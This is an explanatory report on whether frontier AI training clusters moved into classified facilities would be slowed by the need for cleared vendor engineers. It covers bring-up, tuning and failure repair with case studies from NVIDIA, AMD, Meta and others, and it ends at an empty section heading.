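# Cleared on-site vendor engineers for classified GPU and accelerator clusters

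## The cluster, the vendor's engineers and the security rules

AI companies train their largest models on clusters, in which thousands of accelerators connected by fast networks work on one job. An accelerator is a chip built for the parallel arithmetic of AI, such as an NVIDIA or AMD graphics processor (GPU), a Google TPU or an Amazon Trainium chip. The companies that make the chips, servers and networks also supply engineers to their customers. These vendor engineers help with bring-up (the work between delivery of the hardware and the first reliable full-scale job), performance tuning, and failures that the customer's own staff cannot explain.

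A cleared on-site vendor engineer does this work inside a classified facility and has government approval to access classified information. Frontier AI development, the making of the most capable models, is not classified today. According to OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026), OpenAI trains its frontier models at commercial sites, including one with Oracle in Abilene, Texas, and Microsoft's Fairwater supercomputers. If frontier development moved into classified facilities, the vendors' engineers would have to get clearances, work under escort or help from outside.

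### The layers of a cluster

| Layer | What it does | Who makes it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accelerator | The arithmetic | NVIDIA, AMD, Google, Amazon |
| Server and rack | Holds accelerators, ordinary processors, power and cooling | NVIDIA, or a server maker such as Dell using NVIDIA's parts |
| Links within a rack | Fastest exchange of data between neighbouring accelerators | Usually the accelerator's maker (NVIDIA's version is NVLink) |
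| Network between racks | Carries data across the rest of the cluster | NVIDIA, Broadcom, Cisco, Arista and others |
| Firmware | Low-level code stored on each chip, adapter and switch | The maker of that device |
| Driver | Lets the operating system control the accelerator | The accelerator's maker |
| Communication library | Moves and combines data across many accelerators | The accelerator's maker, sometimes the laboratory |
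| Training job | The model's own code and data | The laboratory |

NVIDIA's *Data Center Architecture*, a reference design for cloud operators, puts four GPUs and two CPUs in each tray. A rack holds 18 of these trays and nine trays of switches, for a total of 72 GPUs. Sixteen racks make a pod of 1,152 GPUs, and the design allows 64 pods, or about 74,000 GPUs. The newest racks, the Vera Rubin generation, have the same number of trays. Tom's Hardware's *Behind the scenes at Nvidia's Engineering SuperLab* reports that each of these racks can draw over 200 kilowatts, runs entirely on liquid cooling and has some 5,000 copper cables in the spine that joins its trays. NVIDIA told the reporters that 47 minutes pass between the truck's arrival and power-on, but that is for a single rack, and a cluster needs much more work before it is usable.

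Delay also grows with distance. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes a network at Meta that spans several buildings. Compared with a message between two GPUs in the same rack, delay is 7 times higher to another rack in the same zone, 15 times higher to another zone and 30 times higher to another building. A training job has to handle all of these delays at once. Many GPUs work in lockstep, so one late transfer can leave the others idle, and OpenAI describes large jobs as a kind of amplifier for failures. The laboratory notices that a job has slowed or stopped, but the cause may be in any layer beneath it.

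Those layers seldom come from one company, though NVIDIA supplies a large share of them. A single support package from NVIDIA (2025) covers switches, network adapters, cables, GPUs, drivers and NCCL, its communication library. In NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD*, the compute nodes, cables and network switches are all NVIDIA's own. Other clusters involve more companies. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's newest top-tier AI supercomputers deployed for the first time* describes one in which Dell delivered racks full of NVIDIA chips to the cloud company CoreWeave, which installed them with a hosting company called Switch. A security officer at a classified version of that site would have to consider at least three outside companies before any training began.

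### Three kinds of support staff

The term "vendor engineer" is loose enough to mislead here, because it covers groups that differ considerably in size and in how easily one person can replace another.

Field technicians replace parts and cables by a set procedure. The onsite "customer engineers" in NVIDIA's *Value Add Support Services* are technicians in this sense, because they specialise in swapping hardware. In some regions they arrive within four hours of a completed diagnostic test. On-site debugging is a separate service. Technicians are the easiest group to clear in advance because they can work for a contractor or the site itself rather than the vendor.

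Customer-facing vendor engineers know both the product and the customer's installation. NVIDIA's premium offer includes a "designated solution engineer", who specialises in infrastructure software, computing or networking and works on every case in that field, including debugging and escalation. NVIDIA's *Enterprise Support Services* also lists site reliability engineers, who train the customer's staff to run a cluster, and a professional services team that handles installation and tuning. Much of this help is already remote, as account managers and reliability engineers work off site. These people are presumably useful largely because they have experience with many customers' clusters, which a clearance programme cannot produce on demand.

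Product engineers design the chip, firmware, driver or library and can change it. They are the last step in escalation, in which a fault is passed to people with deeper knowledge of the product. In NVIDIA's *Enterprise Support and Services User Guide*, the most severe cases involve field sales, support and product engineering together. A site that needs ten technicians can take any ten, but a fault in one part of the driver may need one of the few people who wrote that part, and nobody can tell a year ahead which part it will be.

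Product engineers do not always have to travel, because customers sometimes run their workloads at the vendor's site. NVIDIA told reporters on the laboratory visit that racks in its own building were running workloads for OpenAI. A classified programme could not send its jobs there unless NVIDIA's building and the people in it met the same rules as the programme's own site.

When a cluster has several vendors, someone must also decide which one is responsible for a problem. For one of its NVIDIA-based designs, Cisco takes every customer case first, triages it, and routes some to partners. That works as long as the partners can receive the details.

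### The security terms

American rules clear people and companies separately. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Acronyms and Definitions* defines a personnel clearance as an administrative decision that an individual is eligible for classified information up to a given level. From lowest to highest, the levels are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, based on the damage that disclosure could do to national security. A facility clearance is the equivalent decision about a company. Despite its name, it applies to the company rather than a building, and it does not by itself let the company store classified material. A vendor's staff can get personnel clearances for classified work only under a facility clearance.

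Need-to-know is a further decision by the holder of the information about whether a person needs it for the task. An engineer with a Top Secret clearance therefore has no general right to read a laboratory's training code.

A SCIF, or sensitive compartmented information facility, is an accredited room or building for the most closely held intelligence, the kind that concerns sources, methods and analysis. An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a system and the outside world. An escort is an authorised person who stays with and watches a visitor who may not enter or work alone. (Readers who look up "escort" in the federal definitions will find only a cleared person accompanying a shipment. The sense that matters for visitors appears in the security controls of the National Institute of Standards and Technology.)

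### Why the question arises now

In 2024 RAND, an American research institute, published *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report on protecting the numerical parameters of a trained model. The highest of its security levels, Security Level 5 (SL5), means protection against the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, has been working since March 2025 on how a laboratory could build to that level. Its participants include laboratory executives, data centre operators and chip providers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

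The group's first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), came out in March 2026. Its goal is for laboratories to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. It is designed to protect against an adversary with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years to work and a budget of up to $1 billion. The protected network is air-gapped, and a vendor without the top tier of private vetting may enter its rooms only under continuous escort.

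None of this makes the work classified. Thiergart and colleagues borrow construction rules from SCIFs, but they replace government clearances with private vetting and let the company's own security chief accredit the site. They acknowledge that private vetting may not be good enough against such an adversary, and that laboratories may need government involvement, perhaps through classified contracts. A laboratory could therefore face the vendor problem without holding any classified documents, and face a stricter version of it if the government became involved.

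In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a larger role for government, arguing that no existing facility or security plan can both make full use of frontier AI systems and defend them against the most capable states. The plan calls for government-owned data centres with private partners, modelled on the Department of Energy's national laboratories, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. Chip makers would be partners in construction. Access to the finished site would be limited to vetted people necessary to its operation, so it matters a great deal whether a product engineer with one firmware fault to look at counts as necessary.

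Nevo's plan would start with small pilot sites that run models but do not pretrain them. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) likewise proposes SL5 sites to protect already trained models. The earliest secure clusters may therefore do no frontier development, and a good record of vendor support there would be only partial evidence that such support would work at training clusters.

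Protecting secret methods is another reason to watch vendors closely. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that a few lines of code, a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give away a valuable technique. An engineer tuning a training job may come across all three in an afternoon without accessing the model's weights.

Governments and cloud companies have also acted, though less far-reachingly than the proposals. A presidential directive in June 2026 told agencies to guard frontier models and their data centres from foreign adversaries while deepening partnerships with AI companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*). In July, CoreWeave and the contractor Leidos announced a plan to run CoreWeave's cloud inside SCIFs, but they had not yet signed definitive agreements.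 The Next Web's *The AI cloud is heading into the vault* (2026) describes clearance rather than chips as the constraint, but "clearance" there includes accredited buildings as well as people, so the article is weak evidence for a shortage of engineers in particular.

### The argument

The case that vendor engineers would hold back a classified programme has four premises.

1. Frontier clusters need their vendors' own engineers.
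2. Those engineers need direct contact with the running machine.
3. Classified sites admit only cleared or escorted people.
4. Vendors cannot clear enough of the right people.

Therefore classified development would be slower than the same development at a commercial site.

OpenAI's history seems to support Premise 1 strongly. The company built, started and maintained its first three generations of supercomputers in close collaboration with partners, then spent two years developing a new network protocol with AMD, Broadcom, Intel, Microsoft and NVIDIA. A laboratory that did the vendor's work itself would count against the premise, and Meta has partly done this. Si and colleagues built their own communication framework on top of NVIDIA's library and replaced parts of it. Their version cut training step time by up to 12% and made start-up as much as 11 times faster on 96,000 GPUs. However,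 this work covers one of eight layers at one very large company, and it still ran on another company's chips. NVIDIA's premium support terms also leave cluster operations to the customer.

OpenAI needed five other companies to develop its protocol, but that work did not have to happen inside a secure room, and the protocol makes some repairs less urgent. During training, links between two levels of switches dropped out several times a minute with no measurable effect on the job, and OpenAI did not need to prioritise fixing them. Heavy vendor involvement in design could therefore reduce the work vendors need to do on site.

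Premise 2 depends on the word "direct". An engineer can have direct contact with a machine from another continent, and often does. NVIDIA's engineers, for example, may open a remote console with the customer's permission. An air gap rules this out, so today's remote support does not refute the premise, although it shows that physical presence is often unnecessary. Faults that vendors diagnose from logs and test cases alone would be better evidence against it. The terms of NVIDIA's *GPU Expert Support* (2025) provide some evidence of this kind, since they require the customer to supply test cases that NVIDIA can reproduce on an approved platform and allow remote access only by mutual agreement. But the hardest faults on a 100,000-GPU cluster may not reproduce anywhere else. Automation would weaken both premises 1 and 2, and NVIDIA's *Break-Fix Architecture* explicitly aims for it, using software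 to screen, triage and repair faulty nodes with as little human intervention as possible.

Premise 3 is close to a definition, but it allows for escorts, so how much it matters depends on how much an escorted engineer can do. It would also matter less if vendors could finish most of their work before any classified material arrived, because a site might then admit people it would later turn away.

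Premise 4 concerns both the number of cleared vendor staff and their skills. Vendors could disprove it by having enough cleared staff with the skills to fix a cluster's faults, or by getting such staff cleared quickly enough to meet demand. Five hundred cleared technicians would not disprove it if the programme was waiting for one firmware designer. The premise also depends on the first two, because each task that the laboratory's own cleared staff take over, and each fault that a vendor can solve from a log file, reduces the number of cleared vendor staff needed.

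## What vendor engineers do in bring-up and performance tuning

Vendor engineers do much of their work during bring-up, which suits a classified programme because new machines don't yet hold classified data. But an engineer who can rewrite a server's firmware can also tamper with it, and some tuning requires the laboratory's own model. So at each step it matters who does the work and whether they must see anything the laboratory wants to hide.

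NVIDIA sells bring-up as a service. Its infrastructure specialists, known as NVIS, plan the cluster, deploy and test it on site, train the customer's staff and hand it over. NVIDIA's (2025) reference design for B300 clusters assumes that NVIS leads the installation. The company's installation guide for the 72-GPU GB200 and GB300 racks, the generations before Vera Rubin, highly recommends NVIS for every deployment but also includes instructions for customers who don't use it. NVIDIA's involvement is therefore normal but not compulsory.

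### From delivery to acceptance

Vendors do some of the work before the hardware reaches the site. Dell, for example, planned to deliver CoreWeave's first GB300 racks already assembled and tested. The factory can also supply a file listing every component in a rack for the site's management software to import.

On-site work starts with inspection and cabling. Field technicians can work through NVIDIA's *Deployment Summary Validation Checklist*, counting the trays and the eight power shelves in each rack, then checking the power, the cooling and every cable against the design. Another company often helps install the storage. For example, NetApp's staff do the site preparation and basic installation whenever a customer attaches NetApp's A90 storage to one of NVIDIA's standard clusters. A product engineer has little to do at this stage unless the hardware differs from the documents.

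An administrator then installs the management software, configures one compute tray as a model and copies its settings to the others. NVIS normally does this, though a customer's administrators can follow the published steps. But NVIDIA has kept several GB200 installation guides on a partner portal that requires credentials, so a site that wants to do the work itself has to arrange access to those guides.

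Firmware alignment, which means bringing every device to a set of versions that work together, leaves less room for error because the order matters. The installer does a trial run that changes nothing, then updates the baseboard management controller, a small computer in each server that controls its power and firmware. Next, the installer turns the mains power off and on again (a power cycle), updates the boards that carry the GPUs, and repeats the power cycle. The switches inside the rack have a separate order, with three firmware packages, a restart after each, and then a new operating system. Network cards and power shelves follow. According to NVIDIA, skipping a power cycle can leave the controller in an inconsistent state, and other common causes of failure are misnamed files and packages that do not match the hardware revision.

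A careful administrator can do all of that but cannot decide which versions belong together. NVIDIA's Mission Control software compares each tray and switch with a reference file of expected versions, which customers can get from the NVIS team. The file has to keep up with new releases, and NVIDIA's installation guide lists four firmware releases for the GB200 alone, the latest with files dated 15 July 2026. If the correct package fails on the hardware it was made for, the problem goes to the people who wrote the firmware. A site could therefore depend on NVIDIA's engineers for this help even if it never let them on site.

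The next step is to test individual machines and racks. Mission Control checks the processors, GPUs, memory, storage, network, software and firmware of each node (one server in the cluster), then benchmarks the node and the rack. It ends with a burn-in, a long calculation meant to expose parts that fail under sustained load. The operator picks a rack, starts the tests and reads a list of passes and failures. The default time limit for the full set of tests is four hours. Technicians replace whatever failed, and the operator reruns the tests. This is the most automated part of bring-up and probably the easiest to hand to a site's own cleared staff.

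The operator runs link tests on the network between racks to check that every connection exists and runs at its expected speed. A technician handles bad cables and transceivers. If a link tests well alone but slows under traffic, the operator may need someone from the switch or network-card vendor who knows how the switch and card negotiate.

Collective-communication tests then make many GPUs exchange data at once. In training, GPUs constantly combine their results (an operation called AllReduce) or collect pieces of data that other GPUs hold (AllGather). One NVIDIA deployment guide starts with eight GPUs in a single node and moves to 32 GPUs in four nodes. Mission Control goes from one rack to several, then repeats the test for longer. Enlarging the test gradually makes problems easier to diagnose, since a sudden drop in speed points to whatever was added last.

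These tests can miss faults. *Guard* (2026), a paper on finding slow nodes in large clusters, explains that collective tests typically run for a few seconds under ideal conditions. NVIDIA's communication library, NCCL, can also route traffic around a damaged link, so the test passes even though the cluster has less bandwidth than it should. Short burn-in tests can pass a node whose GPUs run unevenly under sustained load. The paper's remedy is a longer test of whole-job performance before a node returns to service. A site's own staff could run that test too, but someone has to know that a pass on the standard test may mean little.

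The trial training job is the last technical step. Mission Control trains a 15-billion-parameter language model on made-up data, so an uncleared engineer could watch it without learning anything about the laboratory's work. To decide whether to accept the cluster, the customer then needs to know how fast it should be. Under NVIDIA's Exemplar Cloud programme, a cluster passes if it reaches 95% of the speed of NVIDIA's own reference cluster on the same job. CoreWeave's *Why AI Factories Need Proof Before Production* describes one such validation on 576 GPUs (eight racks). A frontier cluster can be more than a hundred times that size, so many problems could still appear at full scale after a pass on 576 GPUs.

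Up to this point almost nothing requires a product engineer in the room, provided that the hardware is familiar and the documents are right.

### New hardware in Batam

In March 2025 neither condition held for the GB200. In *Three Weeks in Batam*, rikkisnah, an engineer in Oracle's cloud division, describes helping to start Oracle's GB200 systems at a data centre in Indonesia. rikkisnah worked on the layer of networking and computing between the hardware and customers' applications. The documentation was incomplete, and the team sometimes wrote the procedures as it went. According to rikkisnah, every issue required bringing together NVIDIA's engineers, Oracle's architects and the local team.

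Some of the NVIDIA engineers in Batam had designed the architecture, which makes them product engineers as this report uses the term. When someone asked about a spike in network delay, specialists in networks, GPUs and systems joined the conversation, and within hours they had found a cause and were testing fixes. After three weeks the team had tested the system against real workloads and fixed critical bottlenecks, though some problems remained.

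This is one participant's enthusiastic recollection. It includes no specific faults or count of NVIDIA staff, so readers cannot use it to estimate how long the job would have taken by telephone. It is still good evidence that designers matter when written procedures do not exist yet, as in Batam. People who have never met a vendor's engineers get the vendor's knowledge through those procedures.

The GB200 now has checklists, automated tests and several rounds of firmware. A classified programme that bought hardware a year after release would have all of these from the start and would probably need fewer product engineers. But frontier laboratories want the newest hardware, and the work of developing these starts again with each generation. In June 2026, CoreWeave became the first cloud company to bring up and validate a Vera Rubin rack. It says every new generation requires re-engineering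 power, cooling, networking and software "in lockstep with NVIDIA".

Even established hardware can need vendor help. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, trained its OLMo 2 models on two clusters of NVIDIA H100 GPUs, one with 1,024 GPUs and the other with 1,280. The H100 had been on sale for some time. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports a burn-in period on both clusters, with problems that ranged from badly seated cables to compute nodes in the wrong order in NCCL. It calls the hardware vendors "indispensable" during this process. Neither fault seems to have needed a chip designer, and experienced staff from any employer might have found them. The laboratory evidently did not have enough such staff, and a new classified site might not either.

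### Four tuning investigations

A cluster that works may still be slow. NVIDIA reports that its partners' clusters routinely run 8% to 12% below its reference cluster, with identical hardware and the same job. On 100,000 GPUs, a 10% shortfall wastes the equivalent of 10,000 of them. The company has published four investigations from its Exemplar Cloud programme in enough detail to ask of each whether the engineer had to be there. (NVIDIA does not record where its engineers actually sat.)

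One partner ran its GB200 jobs inside virtual machines, which let one physical server behave like several. Training steps for DeepSeek-V3 took 12% to 14% longer than on the reference cluster, while those for Llama 3 were within 3%. DeepSeek-V3 launches many very small pieces of GPU work, each of which takes some CPU time, so the engineers examined the CPUs. Nsight Systems, NVIDIA's tool for recording a job's activity over time, showed too much CPU time around these small pieces, but a test of a single CPU core showed no problem. A 30-second recording with perf, a standard Linux tool, then showed that one function used 24% of CPU cycles. That function sends commands to the memory hardware to discard old address mappings, and every such command from a virtual machine had to wait in a single queue on the host. NVIDIA's CPU has a feature that lets virtual machines send these commands straight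 to the hardware. Enabling it closed the gap of about 12%.

This work could be done away from the rack, but it required administrator rights on the host and someone who could recognise what that function's name implied. Cleared site staff could have made the recording and passed it to an NVIDIA engineer elsewhere, if the site was willing to release it. A recording of DeepSeek-V3 reveals nothing secret because the model is public, but a similar recording of a secret model could reveal the order and timing of its operations, which is roughly what a classified programme would be trying to protect.

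The second cluster used H100s and trained Llama 3 12% slower than the reference. Turbostat, which reports processor speeds, showed busy cores running at 3.0 GHz although they could reach 3.8. A setting in the BIOS, the server's start-up firmware, kept idle cores from sleeping deeply, so they used power that the busy cores needed. Numastat, which reports where a program's memory sits, showed that about 18% of memory accesses went to the far side of the server. Background tasks also shared cores with the processes that feed data to the GPUs, which caused stalls of 50 to 100 milliseconds. Letting idle cores sleep deeply recovered about 4%. Moving the background tasks to separate cores and placing memory closer accounted for most of the rest, and the gap fell from 12% to 3%.

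An administrator with the right checklist could have done all of this without NVIDIA, since the BIOS setting is a common default that is wrong for training. NVIDIA's list of fixes includes turning off "mitigations", which on Linux normally means protections against processor flaws such as Spectre. This would matter more at a classified site, where a security officer might refuse to turn them off and accept the lost speed. The vendor's engineer would then have to find another way to recover it.

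The GB300 case was a network problem. Single nodes looked healthy, but at 512 GPUs the cluster showed a 31% performance gap when training a 15-billion-parameter model. Nsight Systems showed GPUs waiting for collective operations to finish. The engineers used NCCL's test programs to test variables one at a time, including memory placement and library versions, and traced the problem to the number of parallel queues per network connection. On NVIDIA's reference cluster, raising this number from one to four cut the time per training step from 1.09 to 0.83 seconds, or 31% more steps per second. A comparison run with a different version of NCCL was still faster, at 0.76 seconds.

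This is the clearest example of work that did not require an engineer on site, because NVIDIA could reproduce the slowness and measure the fix on its own machines. NVIDIA did need to know the sizes of the messages the job sends. It warns against raising the setting everywhere, since on other networks or with other message sizes the change may only add load to the processors. For a secret model, someone would have to disclose the message sizes or build a harmless job that imitates them.

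In the last investigation, a virtualised cluster of B200 GPUs ran between 13% and 53% below the reference, though NCCL's tests on the host showed normal speed. The engineers repeated the comparison inside the container, the sealed software environment for the training job, and found that collective operations were two to four times slower there. NCCL uses a file that describes how the GPUs and network cards connect. This file was on the host but missing from the container, so NCCL inferred the layout without raising an error. Making the file visible inside the container closed the gap. The check takes only one line to type, but the hard part was knowing to make it, which a vendor can document once for everyone.

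None of the four cases seems to have needed an NVIDIA engineer on site. Three of them also used publicly known models, so a programme could have done the same work before it loaded anything classified. At least for tuning, this weakens Premise 2, the claim that vendor engineers need direct contact with the running machine. But NVIDIA chose these cases to teach customers what to look for, and all of them were resolved by changing a setting. A fault that required new firmware would be less useful for teaching, but it would be a harder test of whether customers can manage without an engineer on site. NVIDIA also says that some problems appear only with the exact model, numerical precision and network conditions of the real run, and early tuning on public models does not help with those.

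### How far vendor help matters

Colossus, xAI's cluster in Memphis, shows that a laboratory working closely with its main vendor can go very fast, but not how much slower xAI would have been alone. NVIDIA (2024) announced that it and xAI had built the 100,000-GPU cluster and the supporting facility in 122 days, and that training began 19 days after the first rack arrived. In the announcement, which was also an advertisement for its network equipment, NVIDIA did not state how many of its staff took part or what they did. It also did not give the number of GPUs in that first job, which may have been far below 100,000. According to Lockwood's notes on the cluster, Supermicro supplied about half the racks and Dell the other half, but the part that either company played in the build is unclear.

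Bring-up recurs as a cluster grows, so it may not all fit into the period before classified data arrives. xAI was already doubling Colossus to 200,000 GPUs when NVIDIA made the announcement. A classified programme that grew the same way could have uncleared engineers bring up the first half before any classified data arrived, but it would need them back for the second half, next to machines already running classified jobs.

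The evidence on NVIDIA's work with the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek comes closer to measuring the effect of help with tuning, but still does not measure it. In a letter of 28 January 2026 (House Select Committee on China, 2026), the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, wrote that NVIDIA's technology development staff had helped DeepSeek achieve major gains in training efficiency. He quoted NVIDIA's records on an "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware". He also quoted an internal report that DeepSeek-V3 had needed only 2.788 million GPU hours on the H800, a chip NVIDIA made for the Chinese market. He added that American developers typically need more.

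NVIDIA replied that China has more than enough domestic chips for its military and that it would make no sense for that military to depend on American technology, according to *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*, a Reuters story in The Standard. In the reply as Reuters reports it, NVIDIA neither disputed the technical help nor said how much it achieved.

The 2.788 million hours are the total for the whole training run. Calculating NVIDIA's contribution would require the total without its help, which nobody has published. DeepSeek's own engineers designed the model and wrote much of the training software. The company had also published the same figure when it released V3, so NVIDIA's staff may have been repeating their customer's result rather than measuring their own. Moolenaar was also arguing for tighter export rules, which gave him a reason to make the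 help sound decisive.

If its quotations are fair, the letter does establish that the work involved co-design, which means adjusting the model, the software and the use of the chip to suit each other. The people doing it have to discuss the model, and at a classified laboratory details of the model would be some of the most sensitive information on the site. An engineer could learn them on a call as easily as in the server room, so clearance and need-to-know matter even if nobody from the vendor ever visits.

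DeepSeek is also an example of on-site vendor engineers failing to solve a customer's problems. After it released its R1 model in January 2025, Chinese regulators encouraged it to switch from NVIDIA's chips to Huawei's Ascend processors, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*, which relies on the Financial Times. DeepSeek tried to train its next model, R2, on Ascend chips and met persistent technical problems. Huawei sent a team of engineers to DeepSeek's data centres, but even with them there, DeepSeek reportedly never completed a fully successful training run. It went back to NVIDIA's chips for training and kept Huawei's for running finished models, according to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek reportedly urged by Chinese authorities to train new model*.

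No public account lists what Huawei's engineers tried, and the reports trace back to unnamed sources. The faults were probably ones that a visiting team could not fix. SiliconANGLE (2025) cites analysts who thought the Ascend chips were unstable and had slow connections between chips, and an AI researcher at Berkeley who said people considered the software inferior to NVIDIA's. An engineer on site can change a setting or write a workaround, but can't speed up a slow connection between chips because it is part of the hardware.

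The case suggests that a product's maturity can matter more than the number of vendor engineers on site, though Huawei's team might have made a bad situation better. A classified programme that could not clear many vendor engineers would have good reason to choose hardware that others had already made to work.

### AMD, Google and the other vendors

AMD has the best-documented alternative to NVIDIA. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (Anthony, Tokpanov and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at the AI company Zyphra, with co-authors from IBM and AMD, trained a model entirely on AMD's GPUs and network cards, with switches from Arista. Three of the paper's 21 authors worked at AMD, four at IBM and none at Arista. This suggests that the customer led and that the switch vendor was not central, although authorship is a poor measure of who did the work or where.

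Some of their tuning depended on how AMD connects its GPUs. In NVIDIA's servers, switches join the GPUs, so a GPU can use its full bandwidth however many others take part in an exchange. In AMD's MI300X servers, a separate link joins each pair of GPUs. If n GPUs take part, each gets (n − 1) × 64 gigabytes per second, which is 64 for two GPUs and 448 for all eight. Software written for NVIDIA's layout can therefore run slowly on AMD's even if it is otherwise correct. Zyphra's rule was to spread an operation over all eight GPUs in a server or not to spread it at all.

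Zyphra also measured how fast the GPU multiplied matrices of many shapes, recorded the best method for each, and rounded its model's dimensions to shapes that ran well. One standard software component performed poorly on AMD's chips, so Zyphra wrote its own. Zyphra published its design, so it had no reason to hide it from AMD. At a classified laboratory, an AMD engineer who advised on matrix shapes would learn the dimensions of the laboratory's model.

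Operators of NVIDIA clusters have done similar work without NVIDIA. *An Efficient, Reliable and Observable Collective Communication Library* (2025) describes a replacement for NCCL developed by the Chinese cluster operator Infrawaves with the AI company Zhipu and several universities. The library moves some data transfers off the parts of the GPU that do the arithmetic, and it raised training speed by up to 5.28% over NCCL. This library and Meta's own communication framework are strong evidence that engineers outside a vendor can tune its products. However, few sites can hire engineers good enough to do this work, and a classified site would also have to get them cleared.

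Public evidence on the remaining vendors is thinner. The larger of the two OLMo 2 clusters came from Google Cloud and used Google's own network technology, so the praise for "indispensable" vendors presumably covers Google's engineers. But that cluster used NVIDIA's GPUs, so it provides little evidence about the team behind Google's TPU. Google and Amazon mostly run their own chips in their own data centres, so the chip's maker is also the site's operator. A classified cluster of TPUs or Trainium chips might therefore need fewer outside visitors, although the chips' designers would still need clearances. Broadcom's best-documented contribution is to OpenAI's network protocol, but this is not evidence of who attends a bring-up.

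Tom Brown, chief compute officer at AMD customer Anthropic, said that a single engineer connected an AMD rack to the company's AI model, Claude, told it to bring up the machine and left for the weekend, according to Fierce Network's *AMD launches full-stack AI compute for agentic era*. Performance rose steadily while the engineer was away. The work involved only one rack of an older generation, so it avoided both networking between racks and unexpected problems with new hardware.

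OpenAI's preparation for Helios, AMD's new rack-scale system, involved far more people from the vendor. AMD describes its engineers and OpenAI's as "working side by side" on hardware, software and systems, and debugging together. OpenAI had access to Helios for several months before its planned deployment in the second half of 2026, and the two companies used that time to tune GPT-class models on it. A classified programme could copy this arrangement and do much of its joint tuning in another building, long before the main cluster arrived. But AMD's engineers would have to work with the real model there to tune it, so that building and everyone in it would need the same protection as the classified site.

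## What vendor engineers do when a cluster fails

A site can do most of its bring-up before classified data arrives, but parts keep failing for as long as the cluster runs, so repairs take place around machines that may hold a secret model. Software or a field technician can handle most failures with a set procedure. A few failures have no procedure yet, and the site may need the vendor's product engineers to deal with them.

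### From alarm to repair

On 20 October 2025 a GPU failed in node 71 of a 504-GPU NVIDIA cluster that had been training a language model for 157.6 hours. Lablup, whose software manages the cluster, describes the failure in its report *From Detection to Recovery* (2026). NVIDIA's driver logged one numeric fault code for an error on the NVLink connections and another for a GPU that had "fallen off the bus", meaning the server could no longer detect it. The training process on that node ended, and the rest of the job could not continue without it.

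The fault was easy to detect here because the driver raised an error. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that faults with a clear error message take ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, about a minute to detect and 2 to 15 minutes to trace to a machine. A little over a tenth of the company's incidents have no such message. Most of these are jobs that hang, and NCCL may wait 30 or 60 minutes before it reports a hang. Engineers took more than an hour and a half to diagnose one hang manually.

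Meta has built a tool that identifies the GPUs holding up a stalled job. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tool identified the right server in 97.8% of about 1,500 deliberately caused failures. The test jobs used only hundreds of GPUs each. An engineer who knows which server failed may also still not know why it failed.

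When a node produces a hardware code like the ones from node 71, Lablup's software takes it out of use and moves the job to a spare. The job then restarts from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and the state of its training. The cluster had 63 nodes and the job needed 60, which left three spares. In the main phase of training, the cluster saved a checkpoint about every 2.2 hours, and loading one took a median of 31 minutes.

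By now the job may be running again, although nobody knows why the GPU failed. Wan and colleagues recommend restoring the job before looking for the exact cause, and their system quickly removes suspect machines, sometimes a whole group. At a classified site, a delay in admitting a vendor engineer would then keep a few machines out of use rather than the whole cluster.

Diagnosis of the isolated node starts with the error code, because NVIDIA publishes a remedy for each code. The operator restarts the program after a contained memory error, resets the GPU after an NVLink error, and reboots the server if a GPU has fallen off the bus. None of this requires a vendor engineer, but the remedy doesn't always last. Node 71 failed again on 9 November with the same two codes, and on 29 November with a different one.

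When resets stop working, a technician replaces the part, often at a threshold set by the vendor. For example, a GPU can swap a defective row of memory for a spare, and once it has done so for eight uncorrectable errors in one memory bank, it raises a flag that means the GPU needs replacing. NVIDIA advises operators to ignore errors that the hardware corrects by itself, but Lablup watched one GPU accumulate 254 rows with such errors and then disappear from its server without raising an error code. An operator with good records can evidently notice problems that the vendor's rule misses.

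Meta returns faulty memory to the vendor once error rates pass the vendor's threshold (Meta, 2024). The repaired node must pass the same tests as a new one before it rejoins the cluster. A classified site may not be able to return memory that could hold secret data.

*SIGMA* (2025), a paper from Microsoft Research, describes an almost fully automatic version of this sequence on a cluster of about 2,000 accelerators. The software isolates the node, opens a repair ticket with the diagnostic data attached, and tests the replacement when it arrives. Between March and August 2025, the time spent on detection and testing fell from 55.5 hours per node to about 5. Those figures assume replacement hardware is available immediately. In practice, the main limit on repair time was the schedule of the outside staff who service the accelerators. Automation did not shorten the wait for them, and security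 rules at a classified site would make it longer.

If no listed remedy works, or no error code appears, the operator escalates the fault. Before calling the vendor, someone has to check that the laboratory didn't cause it. In one month ByteDance investigated 62 cases of illegal memory access in jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs. The company's own code had caused 41 of them, and hardware or system software the other 21. Infrastructure had caused 21 of 26 hangs. Finding the cause can require reading the training code, which a vendor engineer at a classified laboratory would probably have no need-to-know for. The laboratory's own cleared staff would have to do this part of the triage, however many vendor engineers held clearances.

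Slow parts are harder to trace than dead ones. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication between accelerators, uses the term "gray failures" for faults in which a part keeps working below its normal speed and can slow thousands of training steps. In Lablup's cluster, operators repeatedly excluded nodes 74 and 119 for slowness, which they could detect only by comparing training sessions. Three of the 63 nodes accounted for more than half of all exclusions. A site with enough spares could retire a few such nodes without finding out what was wrong with them.

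### Meta's failure counts

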